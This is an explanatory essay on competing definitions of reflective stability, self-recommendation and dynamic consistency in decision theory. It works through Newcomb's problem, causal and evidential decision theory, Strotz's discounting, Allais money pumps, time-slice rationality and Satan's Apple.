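# Competing definitions of reflective stability, reflective consistency, self-recommendation and dynamic consistency

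## Decision rules, Newcomb's problem and how a rule can be judged by its own standard

Reflective stability, reflective consistency, self-recommendation and dynamic consistency are properties that philosophers and AI alignment researchers ascribe to agents or their decision methods. Each concerns whether an agent, judging by its current standards, would go on deciding as it does. The question arises for a person who makes a plan on Monday and must carry it out on Friday, and for a computer program that can rewrite its own code.

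An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices agree with its earlier plans or preferences. A decision rule is self-recommending if, when used to choose among decision rules, it permits choosing itself. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if its user wishes she had a different one. His encyclopedia entry *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if it will build only successors that think as it does in that regard. Other authors' definitions differ in detail, so they can reach different verdicts on the same agent.

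Newcomb's problem is an example. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable Predictor has already examined her. It put the million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. Her choice cannot change what is in the boxes now.

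Suppose she follows causal decision theory (CDT), which picks the act with the best expected causal effects. She takes both boxes, since that brings her $1,000 more whatever box B holds. Yudkowsky counts her as reflectively inconsistent. If she hears of the game before the Predictor examines her, she will wish she were a one-boxer, because being one would cause the Predictor to fill box B. He calls this wish "wistful regret". In *No Regrets* (2007), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius requires that a rational person be unable to foresee regretting her decisions, and argues that the causal agent in Newcomb's problem meets this requirement. Whatever she might learn about the contents of the boxes, she will still prefer two-boxing to one-boxing, and she knows this in advance.

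Yudkowsky and Arntzenius disagree about whether the agent has regrets, yet both reason correctly because they compare different things. Yudkowsky compares ways of deciding, as evaluated before the Predictor acts. Arntzenius compares the values the agent assigns to two acts before and after she receives new information.

### Expected utility and the two answers to Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists commonly describe an agent by her credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and her utilities, which are numbers that measure how much she values each way things could turn out. The expected utility of an act is an average of these utilities, weighted by probability. The philosopher Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes it in a form that leaves room for more than one theory:

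EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for the probability of w used to evaluate act a. In evidential decision theory (EDT), that probability is the agent's credence in w conditional on a, which is how likely she would think w is if she learned that she had done a. In CDT, it is her credence in w "imaged" on a. To image on an act, she moves her credence in each world where she does not perform the act to the most similar world, or worlds, where she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities depend on the option in both theories, but CDT takes that dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

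Let utility equal dollars, and let the Predictor be right 99% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers alike. The payoffs are these:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT, the act is evidence about the column. Conditional on one-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.99, and conditional on two-boxing with probability 0.01:

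- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore favours taking only box B by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it favours one-boxing whenever the Predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

For CDT the calculation is easiest in a version due to the philosopher David Lewis, which Arntzenius also uses. The agent lists the causal situations she might be in, works out what each act would bring in each of them, and weights the results by her unconditional credence in each situation. Here there are two situations, box B full and box B empty. Write p for her credence that it is full:

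- One-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever p is. The predictor's 99% accuracy matters only through its effect on p. If the agent is sure that she will take both boxes, p is about 0.01, so she expects about $11,000 from two-boxing and $10,000 from one-boxing. She agrees with the evidential theorist that one-boxers generally leave richer, but denies that one-boxing now would make her richer.

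Many people have the opposite intuition about a medical case. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while gum protects against the abscesses. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers of the gene and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. Yet most chewers carry the gene, so a person who finds herself chewing has evidence that she is at higher risk. EDT, as Yudkowsky reads it, recommends not chewing, while CDT recommends chewing. Some defenders of EDT reply that a reflective evidential agent would also chew (the "tickle defence"), but they generally think the same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

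### Acts, plans, rules and successors

Suppose the agent learns at nine o'clock that the Predictor will examine her at noon and that she will face the boxes at one. An act is something she can do at a single moment, such as taking both boxes. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) defines a plan as a proposition that specifies what the agent does at each choice point. One plan is to make no promises at nine and take both boxes at one.

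A decision rule is a function that takes a decision problem and the agent's beliefs and values, and returns the options it permits. CDT and EDT are rules in this sense. A rule covers problems that the agent will never meet, and it can permit several options when they tie. Meacham works with a related concept, the comprehensive strategy, which maps every decision problem to exactly one act, so a rule that leaves ties open corresponds to many strategies.

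Meacham quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so a sufficiently general rule applies to it. At nine o'clock our causal agent can use her own formula to compare plain CDT with a patched rule that differs only in taking just box B in Newcomb's problem. Adopting the patch before noon affects what the Predictor finds. If the Predictor remains 99% accurate, the causal expected utilities are 990,000 for the patch and 11,000 for plain CDT, the same values that EDT assigned to the two acts. CDT applied at nine o'clock therefore favours the patched rule over plain CDT.

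After noon, CDT instead favours keeping plain CDT, because the patch can no longer influence the box and would only cost its user $1,000. Meacham describes a version in which the Predictor acts before the agent is born. In that version, adopting the patch is never worthwhile by CDT's standard, even if she can bind herself.

A machine might actually choose its future decision rule by editing its own program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any agent that is part of the environment it acts on, and that has versatile enough actuators, can in principle change its own source code. An agent can also build a successor, meaning either a new agent or its own later self after a rewrite. If the successor reasons better than its builder, the builder may approve of how the successor decides and still be unable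 to check its conclusions.

Binding oneself is a more modest power, and Meacham distinguishes two versions of it. In the first, the agent has extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some strategy would have produced. In the second, she has only extra willpower, which lets her do what she planned. Some tests don't require any such power. Schwarz notes that every popular form of decision theory can evaluate merely hypothetical options, so one can ask which plan an agent would choose if she could choose among plans. Yudkowsky's test also applies to people who cannot modify themselves, since a two-boxer can wish in advance that she were a one-boxer without being able to become one.

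### Five questions for any definition

A definition in this family gives a definite verdict only when its author has settled five things.

1. What does the definition judge? It may be an act, a plan, a rule, a goal or a way of reasoning, and an agent can pass on one count and fail on another. The causal agent who adopts the patch at nine o'clock changes her rule and keeps her goal, which is still to get as much money as possible.

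2. By whose standard? An onlooker who counts winnings will fault the two-boxer, and evidential theorists press the point by asking why causal theorists are not rich. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered that the Predictor simply rewards irrationality. That exchange applies an external measure. The terms at issue here apply the agent's own rule, beliefs and values to herself, and the result can be kinder or harsher.

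3. At what time? CDT rejects itself at nine and approves of itself at one, with the same two candidates before it, so a definition that leaves out the time has no single answer in this case.

4. Against which alternatives? If EDT were the only other rule available, the causal agent would have to set her gain in Newcomb's problem against the harm that she expects from EDT in cases like the chewing gum. The patched rule spares her that cost. Yudkowsky adds that she might prefer some third algorithm to both CDT and the patch. On his definition a single preferred algorithm is enough to make her reflectively inconsistent, so the test grows harder to pass as the list of candidates grows longer.

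5. Must the agent merely permit the thing, or permit nothing else? A satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility is good enough, will approve of building another satisficer. It may also approve of building a maximizer, an agent that always seeks the highest expected utility, because it expects the results to be good enough too. Yudkowsky calls the satisficer reflectively consistent for the first reason and denies that it is reflectively stable for the second.

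Yudkowsky and Arntzenius both find regret, but they test for it differently. Yudkowsky uses a rule's own standard to compare it with every other algorithm before the prediction is made. Arntzenius requires the values an agent assigns to her available acts to match what she expects those values to be once she knows more, and his test involves no alternative rules.

### Telling a verbal dispute from a real one

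If a dispute is merely verbal, the proper response would be to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. Calling a dispute merely verbal is therefore a serious charge that needs a test, and Chalmers (2011) offers one in *Verbal Disputes*.

On Chalmers's account, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people dispute whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. The dispute ends once people separate the two meanings.

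In Chalmers's method of elimination, the parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be more than verbal and must be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that agreeing on the new sentence would lead reasonable parties to agree on the old one. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was verbal, with one exception. A variant of the method replaces the contested word with two subscripted words, one for each party's definition.

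The causal agent in Newcomb's problem has regret in one sense of the word, because before the prediction she ranks another rule above her own. In a second sense she has none, because she cannot foresee that new evidence will change the value she sets on her acts. Yudkowsky and Arntzenius can each accept both statements, and to that extent their disagreement is verbal.

Yudkowsky and Arntzenius still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent takes only box B, and he treats regret₁ in the problem as a symptom of what is wrong with CDT. Arntzenius considers the complaint that causal theorists end up poor and dismisses it. We can state this disagreement without the words "regret" or "consistent", so the original dispute was at most partly verbal.

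One could also ban "rational", but Chalmers's exception may apply. Some words express concepts so basic that the parties cannot state their disagreement without them. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral term is "good". Its speakers could not restate a moral dispute without that word, but the dispute could still be real. "Rational" and "ought" may be just as basic to theories of choice. If so, failure to find substitutes for them would not show that one-boxers and two-boxers are talking past each other.

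Chalmers also warns of merely verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. Two authors who both demand that a rational agent be "consistent" may be asking for different properties. Calling an agent consistent also sounds like praise, and calling it inconsistent sounds like blame. Chalmers notes that such associations can make a choice of words matter in practice. Yudkowsky, however, allows that an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without having been irrational, for instance when a powerful being threatens to harm her family unless she changes how she decides.

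## Dynamic consistency: keeping to a plan over time

The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who works out the best spending plan for the coming years will follow it. He found that she will generally depart from it even if all her expectations about her means and future desires prove correct.

Strotz traced the problem to the way people discount the future. In his model, at time τ she chooses the consumption path C(t) that maximises

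∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

where u measures how much she enjoys her consumption at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t lies from the present. A date can also matter for its own sake. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches. If he discounts it because it is far off, the weight changes as it draws near, and only this kind of discounting can upset a plan.

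Suppose she gives today's enjoyment a weight of 1, tomorrow's 0.5 and the next day's 0.45. On Thursday she compares a treat worth 100 on Friday with a treat worth 120 on Saturday, and prefers the later one by 54 to 50. On Friday she prefers the earlier treat by 100 to 60, though only the date has changed, because that treat now has its full weight. If each day of delay instead multiplied the weight by 0.9, she would prefer the Saturday treat on both days. Strotz proved that, in his model, she is sure to confirm her earlier plans only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, that is, if she discounts at a constant rate. He called this the "harmony case".

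Strotz did not conclude that everyone else is irrational. He thought it rational to expect the conflict and prepare for it, but not to obey a plan merely because it once looked best. One strategy is to precommit, either by removing future options or by attaching a penalty to them. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. The other strategy, "consistent planning", is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow.

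### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, and Ulysses is still the standard example. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but once he hears them he will want to steer towards them.

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and assumes he will keep to it. A naive Ulysses sails up to the Sirens unbound and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want at each later point and picks the best course available given those predictions. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, and if he had no rope, he would avoid the island and miss the song. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it, even if he prefers something else when the time comes. A resolute Ulysses listens to the Sirens unbound and sails on as he had planned.

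The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice. According to Yudkowsky, McClennen objected that sophistication is second best, because sophisticated choosers pay for ropes and contracts that resolute choosers do not need. The economist John Hey and a colleague looked for these types in an experiment where subjects made two successive decisions about allocating money, with a random event in between. Most subjects behaved resolutely, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. This is evidence that people can be resolute, but not that it is rational to be.

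### The Allais preferences and the two pennies

Discounting is not the only source of reversals. The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of preferences in 1953 that produces them even when all the prizes arrive at the same time. Yudkowsky uses these four gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Probability of winning it |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500 | 33/34 |
| B | $2,400 | certain |
| C | $2,500 | 33/100 |
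| D | $2,400 | 34/100 |

Many people prefer B to A and also prefer C to D. Yet C is simply a 34% chance of playing A, and D is a 34% chance of playing B. No utility function fits both preferences. If we set the utility of $0 at zero, preferring B to A requires

u(2,400) > 33/34 · u(2,500)

and multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives

34/100 · u(2,400) > 33/100 · u(2,500)

so D should be better than C. The principle that this pattern violates is called independence. It holds that if one gamble is better than another, then a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second, other things being equal.

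Yudkowsky turns the pattern into a money pump, which is a series of trades that leaves a person poorer even though she accepts each one. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, at five past twelve, a switch determines her prize. If the switch is set to Y, she receives $2,400. If it is set to X, someone rolls a 34-sided die, and she receives $2,500 unless the die shows 34. The switch starts at Y.

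Before noon, X gives her gamble C and Y gives her gamble D. She prefers C, so she pays a penny to move the switch to X. There is a 34% chance that the game continues after the first roll. If it does, X now gives her A and Y gives her B. She prefers B, so she pays a second penny to move the switch back. Whether or not the game continues, she ends up with less than if she had left the switch alone. If it ends at noon, she has nothing and is a penny down. If it continues, she has $2,400 less two cents instead of the full $2,400.

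Only a naive chooser behaves like this. A sophisticated chooser with the same preferences foresees that she would move the switch back, so she doesn't pay the first penny and ends up with D. She might still pay someone to lock the switch at X. A resolute chooser pays one penny, leaves the switch at X, and gets the gamble she preferred at the start.

Someone who maximises expected utility does what she plans, as Sarin and Wakker (1998) put it, and needs neither foresight nor resolve to do so here. Surviving the first roll multiplies the expected utility of both X and Y by 100/34, so their ranking cannot change.

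The economist Peter Hammond argued in the other direction, deriving expected utility from conditions on behaviour over time. He required an agent to judge actions purely by their consequences, which he called consequentialism. If two decision trees offer the same possible consequences, her behaviour should lead to the same consequences in both. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond's conclusion that a tree's structure "must be irrelevant to the consequences of acceptable or recommended behavior." Hammond also required an agent to behave the same way in part of a tree as she would if that part were the whole tree. He derived independence by applying these conditions to all finite trees, and expected utility maximisation by adding a continuity assumption. Hammond (2022) restates the idea in terms of regret, calling preferences "prerational" if some rule of behaviour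 can be explained as avoiding regrettable consequences in all predictable circumstances.

Critics accept that Hammond's premises together rule out Allais preferences, but deny that dynamic consistency does so by itself. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), the economist Mark Machina replied that such arguments rely on an unstated premise, consequentialism, which is a dynamic version of the separability that people with Allais preferences reject. Suppose that at one minute past twelve the player still takes into account the 66% risk she has just run of getting nothing. She may then go on preferring X, as she planned, because for her the situation differs from a fresh choice between A and B. Etchart (2002) likewise argues that an agent can violate expected utility and remain dynamically consistent, but her choices then depend on risks she has already run. Hammond's consequentialism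 rules this out, so the Allais case alone cannot settle whether she should change her preferences or let past risks affect her choices.

### Three conditions that share the name

So far, dynamic consistency has meant that an agent's preferences do not reverse. When she reaches a situation, she still prefers the options she preferred when she planned for it. The naive Allais agent fails this first condition, and so does anyone outside Strotz's harmony case whose discounting leads her to overturn a plan.

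Paying to bind oneself is not proof of a reversal. Yudkowsky takes an example from McClennen in which one player, Row, moves first, and another, Column, responds. Row can trust Column or be cautious, and Column can show restraint or exploit Row. Their payoffs, with Row's first, are as follows:

| | Column shows restraint | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row is cautious | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

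Column does better by exploiting Row, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and is cautious, so each gets 2. Column would pay 0.2 for a visible commitment to restraint, because Row would then trust her and she would end up with 2.8. Unlike Ulysses, who pays to restrain himself, she pays to influence Row, and her preferences never change.

The second condition, from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, is that every choosable plan is implementable. Schwarz considers ideally rational agents with stable desires who learn nothing relevant about the world between one choice and the next. A plan is choosable if it would be a rational choice in a hypothetical problem whose options are all the possible plans. It is implementable if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally choose what the plan prescribes. His earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*,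 also considers the converse, that every implementable plan is choosable.

Schwarz shows that a version of CDT can violate the condition, using a case adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In stage 1 the agent faces a modified Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to one-box and nothing otherwise. She may also let a fair coin decide. The predictor infallibly foresees her choice, including a choice to toss the coin, but cannot foresee how the coin lands. In stage 2, before anyone opens the box, she must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the total payoffs, with averages for the coin.

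| Plan | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "accurate" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "inaccurate" | $125 | $25 |

Schwarz's preferred CDT permits an option only if it still has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. If several options pass, the agent must take the best of them. If she supposes that she will take one box and bet "accurate", she will be sure that the predictor expected one-boxing, and taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" will look better, at $175 against $125. Every plan without the coin fails in a similar way. The only plan she may choose is to toss the coin and bet "inaccurate", which has an expected payoff of $75.

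If she faces the choices one at a time, she will bet "accurate" after taking one box, because she will then be sure that the predictor was right. Knowing this in stage 1, she expects $125 from one-boxing and only $25 from two-boxing. One-boxing is the best stable choice, so she cannot rationally carry out the plan with the coin. She also ends up richer than if she had controlled both choices at once. Schwarz explains that such control is bad news here, because with it she could not rationally intend to one-box, and so could not be confident that the opaque box is full.

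Her preferences have not reversed. In his earlier post on the version without the coin, Schwarz points out that after stage 1 the agent still prefers the combination of taking two boxes and betting on "inaccurate". She never controls both acts together.

Schwarz says the most popular formulation in the literature is weaker. It requires only that, if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it stays choosable after the agent has carried out the earlier parts. The coin case meets this requirement, because an agent who has somehow tossed the coin can still rationally bet "inaccurate". Schwarz sees little point in the weaker principle on its own. He asks why an agent's attitude to a plan should stay the same while she carries it out if it would be irrational to begin.

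The third condition, Yudkowsky's, concerns when an agent decides. He calls a problem time-invariant if the outcome of taking a given action at a given time doesn't depend on when the agent decided to take it. In such a problem, a dynamically consistent agent doesn't need to decide early, so she never pays for a precommitment or relies on resolve to carry out an earlier decision. Yudkowsky later treats reflective consistency as a generalisation of dynamic consistency.

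He illustrates it with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. An agent will drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. One soda gives people an unconscious desire for chocolate, and everyone who drinks it receives $1,000,000. The other gives them an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no reward. Eating vanilla earns $1,000 whichever soda the agent drank. In earlier trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

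If dollars measure utility, an evidential agent in front of the ice cream calculates:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

She therefore eats chocolate. If she could bind herself before drinking, her decision would not be evidence about which soda she gets, because chance would not yet have assigned it. She would then bind herself to vanilla, expecting $501,000 rather than the $500,000 she would expect from chocolate. Her choice changes with when she decides, even though the payoff for a given soda and flavour stays the same, so she fails Yudkowsky's condition.

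She arguably satisfies the other two. Even before the soda arrives, learning that she will later choose vanilla spontaneously would be bad news for her, so her ranking of that prospect has not reversed. And if the ice cream is the only choice point, each plan consists of a single act, so a choosable plan is trivially implementable. She might protest that an early decision and a late one differ in their value as news. Yudkowsky answers that only outcomes should count. He adds that if this answer is fair, a causal agent cannot excuse herself by saying that early and late decisions have different effects. Causal theorists have reason to resist his definition, since it would make their theory dynamically inconsistent in Newcomb's problem too.

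### The arguments that rationality requires consistency

The argument from sure loss starts from the first condition and generalises the case of the two pennies.

1. A dynamically inconsistent agent ranks two options one way now and will rank them the other way later.
2. At each time, she will pay a little for the option that she then prefers.
3. A trader can therefore sell her a switch and afterwards sell her the switch back, which leaves her worse off than if she had refused both.
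4. A rational agent does not make a series of choices that she can know in advance to be worse, by her own lights, than another series open to her.

Premise 2 holds only for naive choosers. A sophisticated chooser who foresees the second trade refuses the first, and a resolute chooser refuses the second. The argument therefore shows that ignoring a coming reversal is foolish, as Strotz had already said, but not that the reversal itself is irrational.

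Premise 4 is open to doubt as well. Schwarz compares a sequence of choices to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do the best they can individually but together do worse than they could have. He argues that an agent who cannot now control her later acts should treat them like someone else's. In a comment on Schwarz's second post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a case that tests this reply. A causal agent picks one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box in a cycle. If a reliable predictor expects her to end up with a certain box, that box is empty, the next one holds $100 and the one after that costs her $100. Whatever she thinks the predictor did, she expects the exchange to gain her $100 before the fee, so she pays. But she could have saved the $60 by picking her final box at the start. Schwarz replies that no plan is choosable in this case,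 but he concedes that the case is worrying.

A different argument appeals to the cost of precommitment, and it applies to sophisticated choosers too.

1. An agent who foresees a reversal will pay to prevent it or settle for a worse plan.
2. An agent without the reversal would get the better result for nothing.
3. It is a failure of rationality to bear costs, by one's own standard, that a different way of deciding would avoid.

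Premise 2 is plausible for Ulysses, because he needs only to stay on course. It may fail for Column, who has to convince Row, and a silent resolution might not do that. Yudkowsky introduced time-invariance to separate these cases. Premise 3 is a criticism of the agent's way of deciding rather than of any particular choice. When Ulysses orders the rope, he makes the best choice open to someone who will later want to steer for the rocks, so the critic must hold that his later disposition is at fault.

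### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2015) argues that a person's choices at different times need not fit together to count as rational. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that what a person ought to do now depends on her present perspective, and that her earlier and later selves are in principle separate decision-makers. Strotz had come close to this view when he described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". David Christensen used a similar comparison, to a married couple, against betting arguments for consistency over time. A husband and wife with different opinions may together accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this does not show that either is irrational.

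In a blog post, Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue that rationality does not require dynamic consistency. He defines a diachronic sure loss as a sequence of actions that is certain to turn out worse than some other sequence, by values that the earlier and later selves share. He argues that the later self chooses only one action, not a sequence, and should choose the action that is best given what she now knows. If a loss results, it comes from two decisions, and neither self had full control over both.

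DiGiovanni allows that the earlier self may still bind the later one, or refuse a tempting first trade because she predicts the second. The time-slice agent thus behaves like a sophisticated chooser, but she has no obligation to carry out a plan merely because she once intended to.

DiGiovanni tests this on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Before the boxes are filled, the agent wants the predictor to expect one-boxing. Later she sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, and taking both gets her $1,000 more. One objection is that both selves want the million. DiGiovanni agrees, but replies that the later self already knows what the boxes contain and cannot make the million any more likely. Another objection is that she is choosing a policy for all such problems, and that one-boxing is the policy that earns the most. He replies that it earns the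 most only when judged from the uncertainty she had before she saw the boxes, so the objection is circular.

Defenders of consistency can press the objection that inconsistency is wasteful. DiGiovanni discusses a version by the writer Joe Carlsmith, based on a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A stranded traveller will get a lift out of the desert only if the driver predicts that she will pay him in the city. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would willingly rig a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni replies by supposing that the traveller's mother, who values the traveller's survival just as much as the traveller does, meets them in the city, and the harmless driver demands that the mother burn $5. The rescue has already happened, so the mother has no reason to do it. In his view, the traveller in the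 city is in the same position.

The comparison is convincing only if a person's earlier intentions bear on her in the same way they bear on her mother, and several philosophers deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, Michael Bratman holds that people who live by planning are under some rational pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it, and that they should also consider how they will see the matter when the plan is complete. David Gauthier and McClennen go further, holding that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, even when it prescribes an act that, taken alone, does not best serve them.

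McClennen also argues that the later self has a reason to keep to the plan. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that he wants a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she acts on it. If her earlier and later selves coordinate, she saves resources that she values at both times. This reply does not simply put the earlier self in charge, and it has some force where the later self would also prefer to be someone who wastes nothing on ropes and penalties to hold herself to a plan.

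It is harder to apply once the agent has received the whole benefit. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She receives the money before the time for drinking and keeps it whether or not she drinks. Gauthier and McClennen accept that if she did well to adopt the plan, she is rationally required to drink. Many philosophers see this result as a reason to reject their view. DiGiovanni holds that she may decline to drink. He grants that convincing oneself in advance that following through is rational can be useful, but he denies that the belief is true.

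## Self-recommendation: whether a decision rule permits its own use

Self-recommendation concerns whether a decision rule permits its own use. Unlike dynamic consistency, which concerns how an agent's choices at different times fit together, it applies even when the agent will choose only once.

David Lewis asked a similar question about belief in 1971. An inductive method sets degrees of belief in light of evidence, and anyone who has one can use it to estimate how accurate various methods will be, including her own. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. To show what is wrong with a method that lacks this property, he imagined a magazine, *Consumer Bulletin*, that advises readers to buy *Consumer Reports* and rates itself unacceptable. Its readers could not trust it completely. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek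 (2025) see the same oddity in a decision rule whose users would do better, by the rule's own standard, if they decided some other way.

Lewis compared methods by their accuracy. For decision rules the natural measure is expected utility, or whatever else the rule maximises. Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a rule is itself a decision problem, so rules can be compared by this measure. In the passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the choice of a rule for handling the whole sequence the "world decision problem". A rule may then recommend a conflicting rule for some worlds and itself for others. For example, CDT recommends the patched rule to a causal agent who learns at nine o'clock that the Predictor will examine her at noon, but not to an agent who will only ever bet on the weather.

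### Meacham's definition

Meacham turns Skyrms's remark into a definition that anyone can apply in steps:

1. A decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every such problem.
2. A perspective is a pair consisting of a credence function and a utility function. It fixes the standpoint from which we evaluate strategies.
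3. For a given rule, find the strategies that describe how someone who follows it might act.
4. Rank all strategies from the chosen perspective by the rule's own measure. For EDT this is evidential expected utility, and for CDT it is causal expected utility.
5. The rule is self-recommending from that perspective if the strategies found in step 3 are among those that rank highest in step 4.

Read literally, step 5 requires every way of following the rule, not just one, to be among the best. This matters little for CDT and EDT, which seldom leave ties between options, but a great deal for more permissive rules.

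No sensible decision rule permits its own use from every perspective, because some agents have good reason to distrust their future selves. Meacham gives three examples and adds a restriction to exclude each kind of case.

In the first example, an agent knows that a coin landed heads and that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. EDT may rank always betting on heads above following EDT, because an EDT follower will have to bet without the information. Her forgetting causes this problem, not a flaw in EDT. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, which means that after learning something, they will believe each proposition to the degree that they previously believed it conditional on what they have learned.

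The second agent cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. If she follows EDT all her life, she will eventually collect money at other people's expense, so by her present values EDT favours a strategy of promoting happiness throughout. Meacham's second restriction, that the agent expects her utilities to stay the same, excludes both her and Strotz's spender, whose discounting makes her overturn her plans.

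The third agent is an alcoholic who enjoys the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. Under EDT, she should stay at home. Yet going to the bar and not drinking ranks higher as a strategy than staying at home, because we evaluate a strategy by how good it would be to follow it, without considering the risk of lapses. Meacham's third restriction removes this mismatch by requiring the agent to have only a negligible credence that she will deviate from the rule.

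### Transparent boxes and Satan's Apple

With these restrictions in place, neither EDT nor CDT is always self-recommending. Meacham's counterexample for EDT is Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The rules bar people who would take one box on seeing box B empty and both on seeing it full, since they would falsify any prediction.

Once the agent has seen what is in the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents, so EDT recommends taking both. But suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and we rank strategies from her perspective before she looks. Taking only box B, whatever is in it, is then worth 990,000, and taking both boxes, whatever is in them, is worth 11,000, as in the original problem.

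EDT thus ranks a strategy its followers will never carry out far above the one they will. The agent forgets nothing, keeps her values and expects to follow EDT, so the three restrictions give no reason to discount the result. The ranking still depends on the perspective from which she evaluates the strategies, since Meacham observes that if her initial credences already included the contents of the boxes, she would never expect one-boxing to make her rich.

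Meacham argues against CDT with a puzzle that has no predictor. Arntzenius and the philosophers Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published it in 2004 under the name Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. He will offer Eve the first piece in one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that after two minutes he will have offered her all of them. Each piece she accepts gives her utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. She regards her decision about each piece as independent of her decisions about the others.

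Consider the first piece. If Eve is going to accept infinitely many of the others, declining this one will not save her, and eating it adds 1/2. If she is going to accept only finitely many others, this one will not get her expelled, and eating it again adds 1/2. She therefore does better to accept it, whatever else she does. The same argument applies to the second piece with a gain of 1/4, and to every later piece. So she accepts them all and ends up with

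(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

She could have had 0 by declining everything, or 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, almost the whole value of the apple, by taking only the first 100 pieces.

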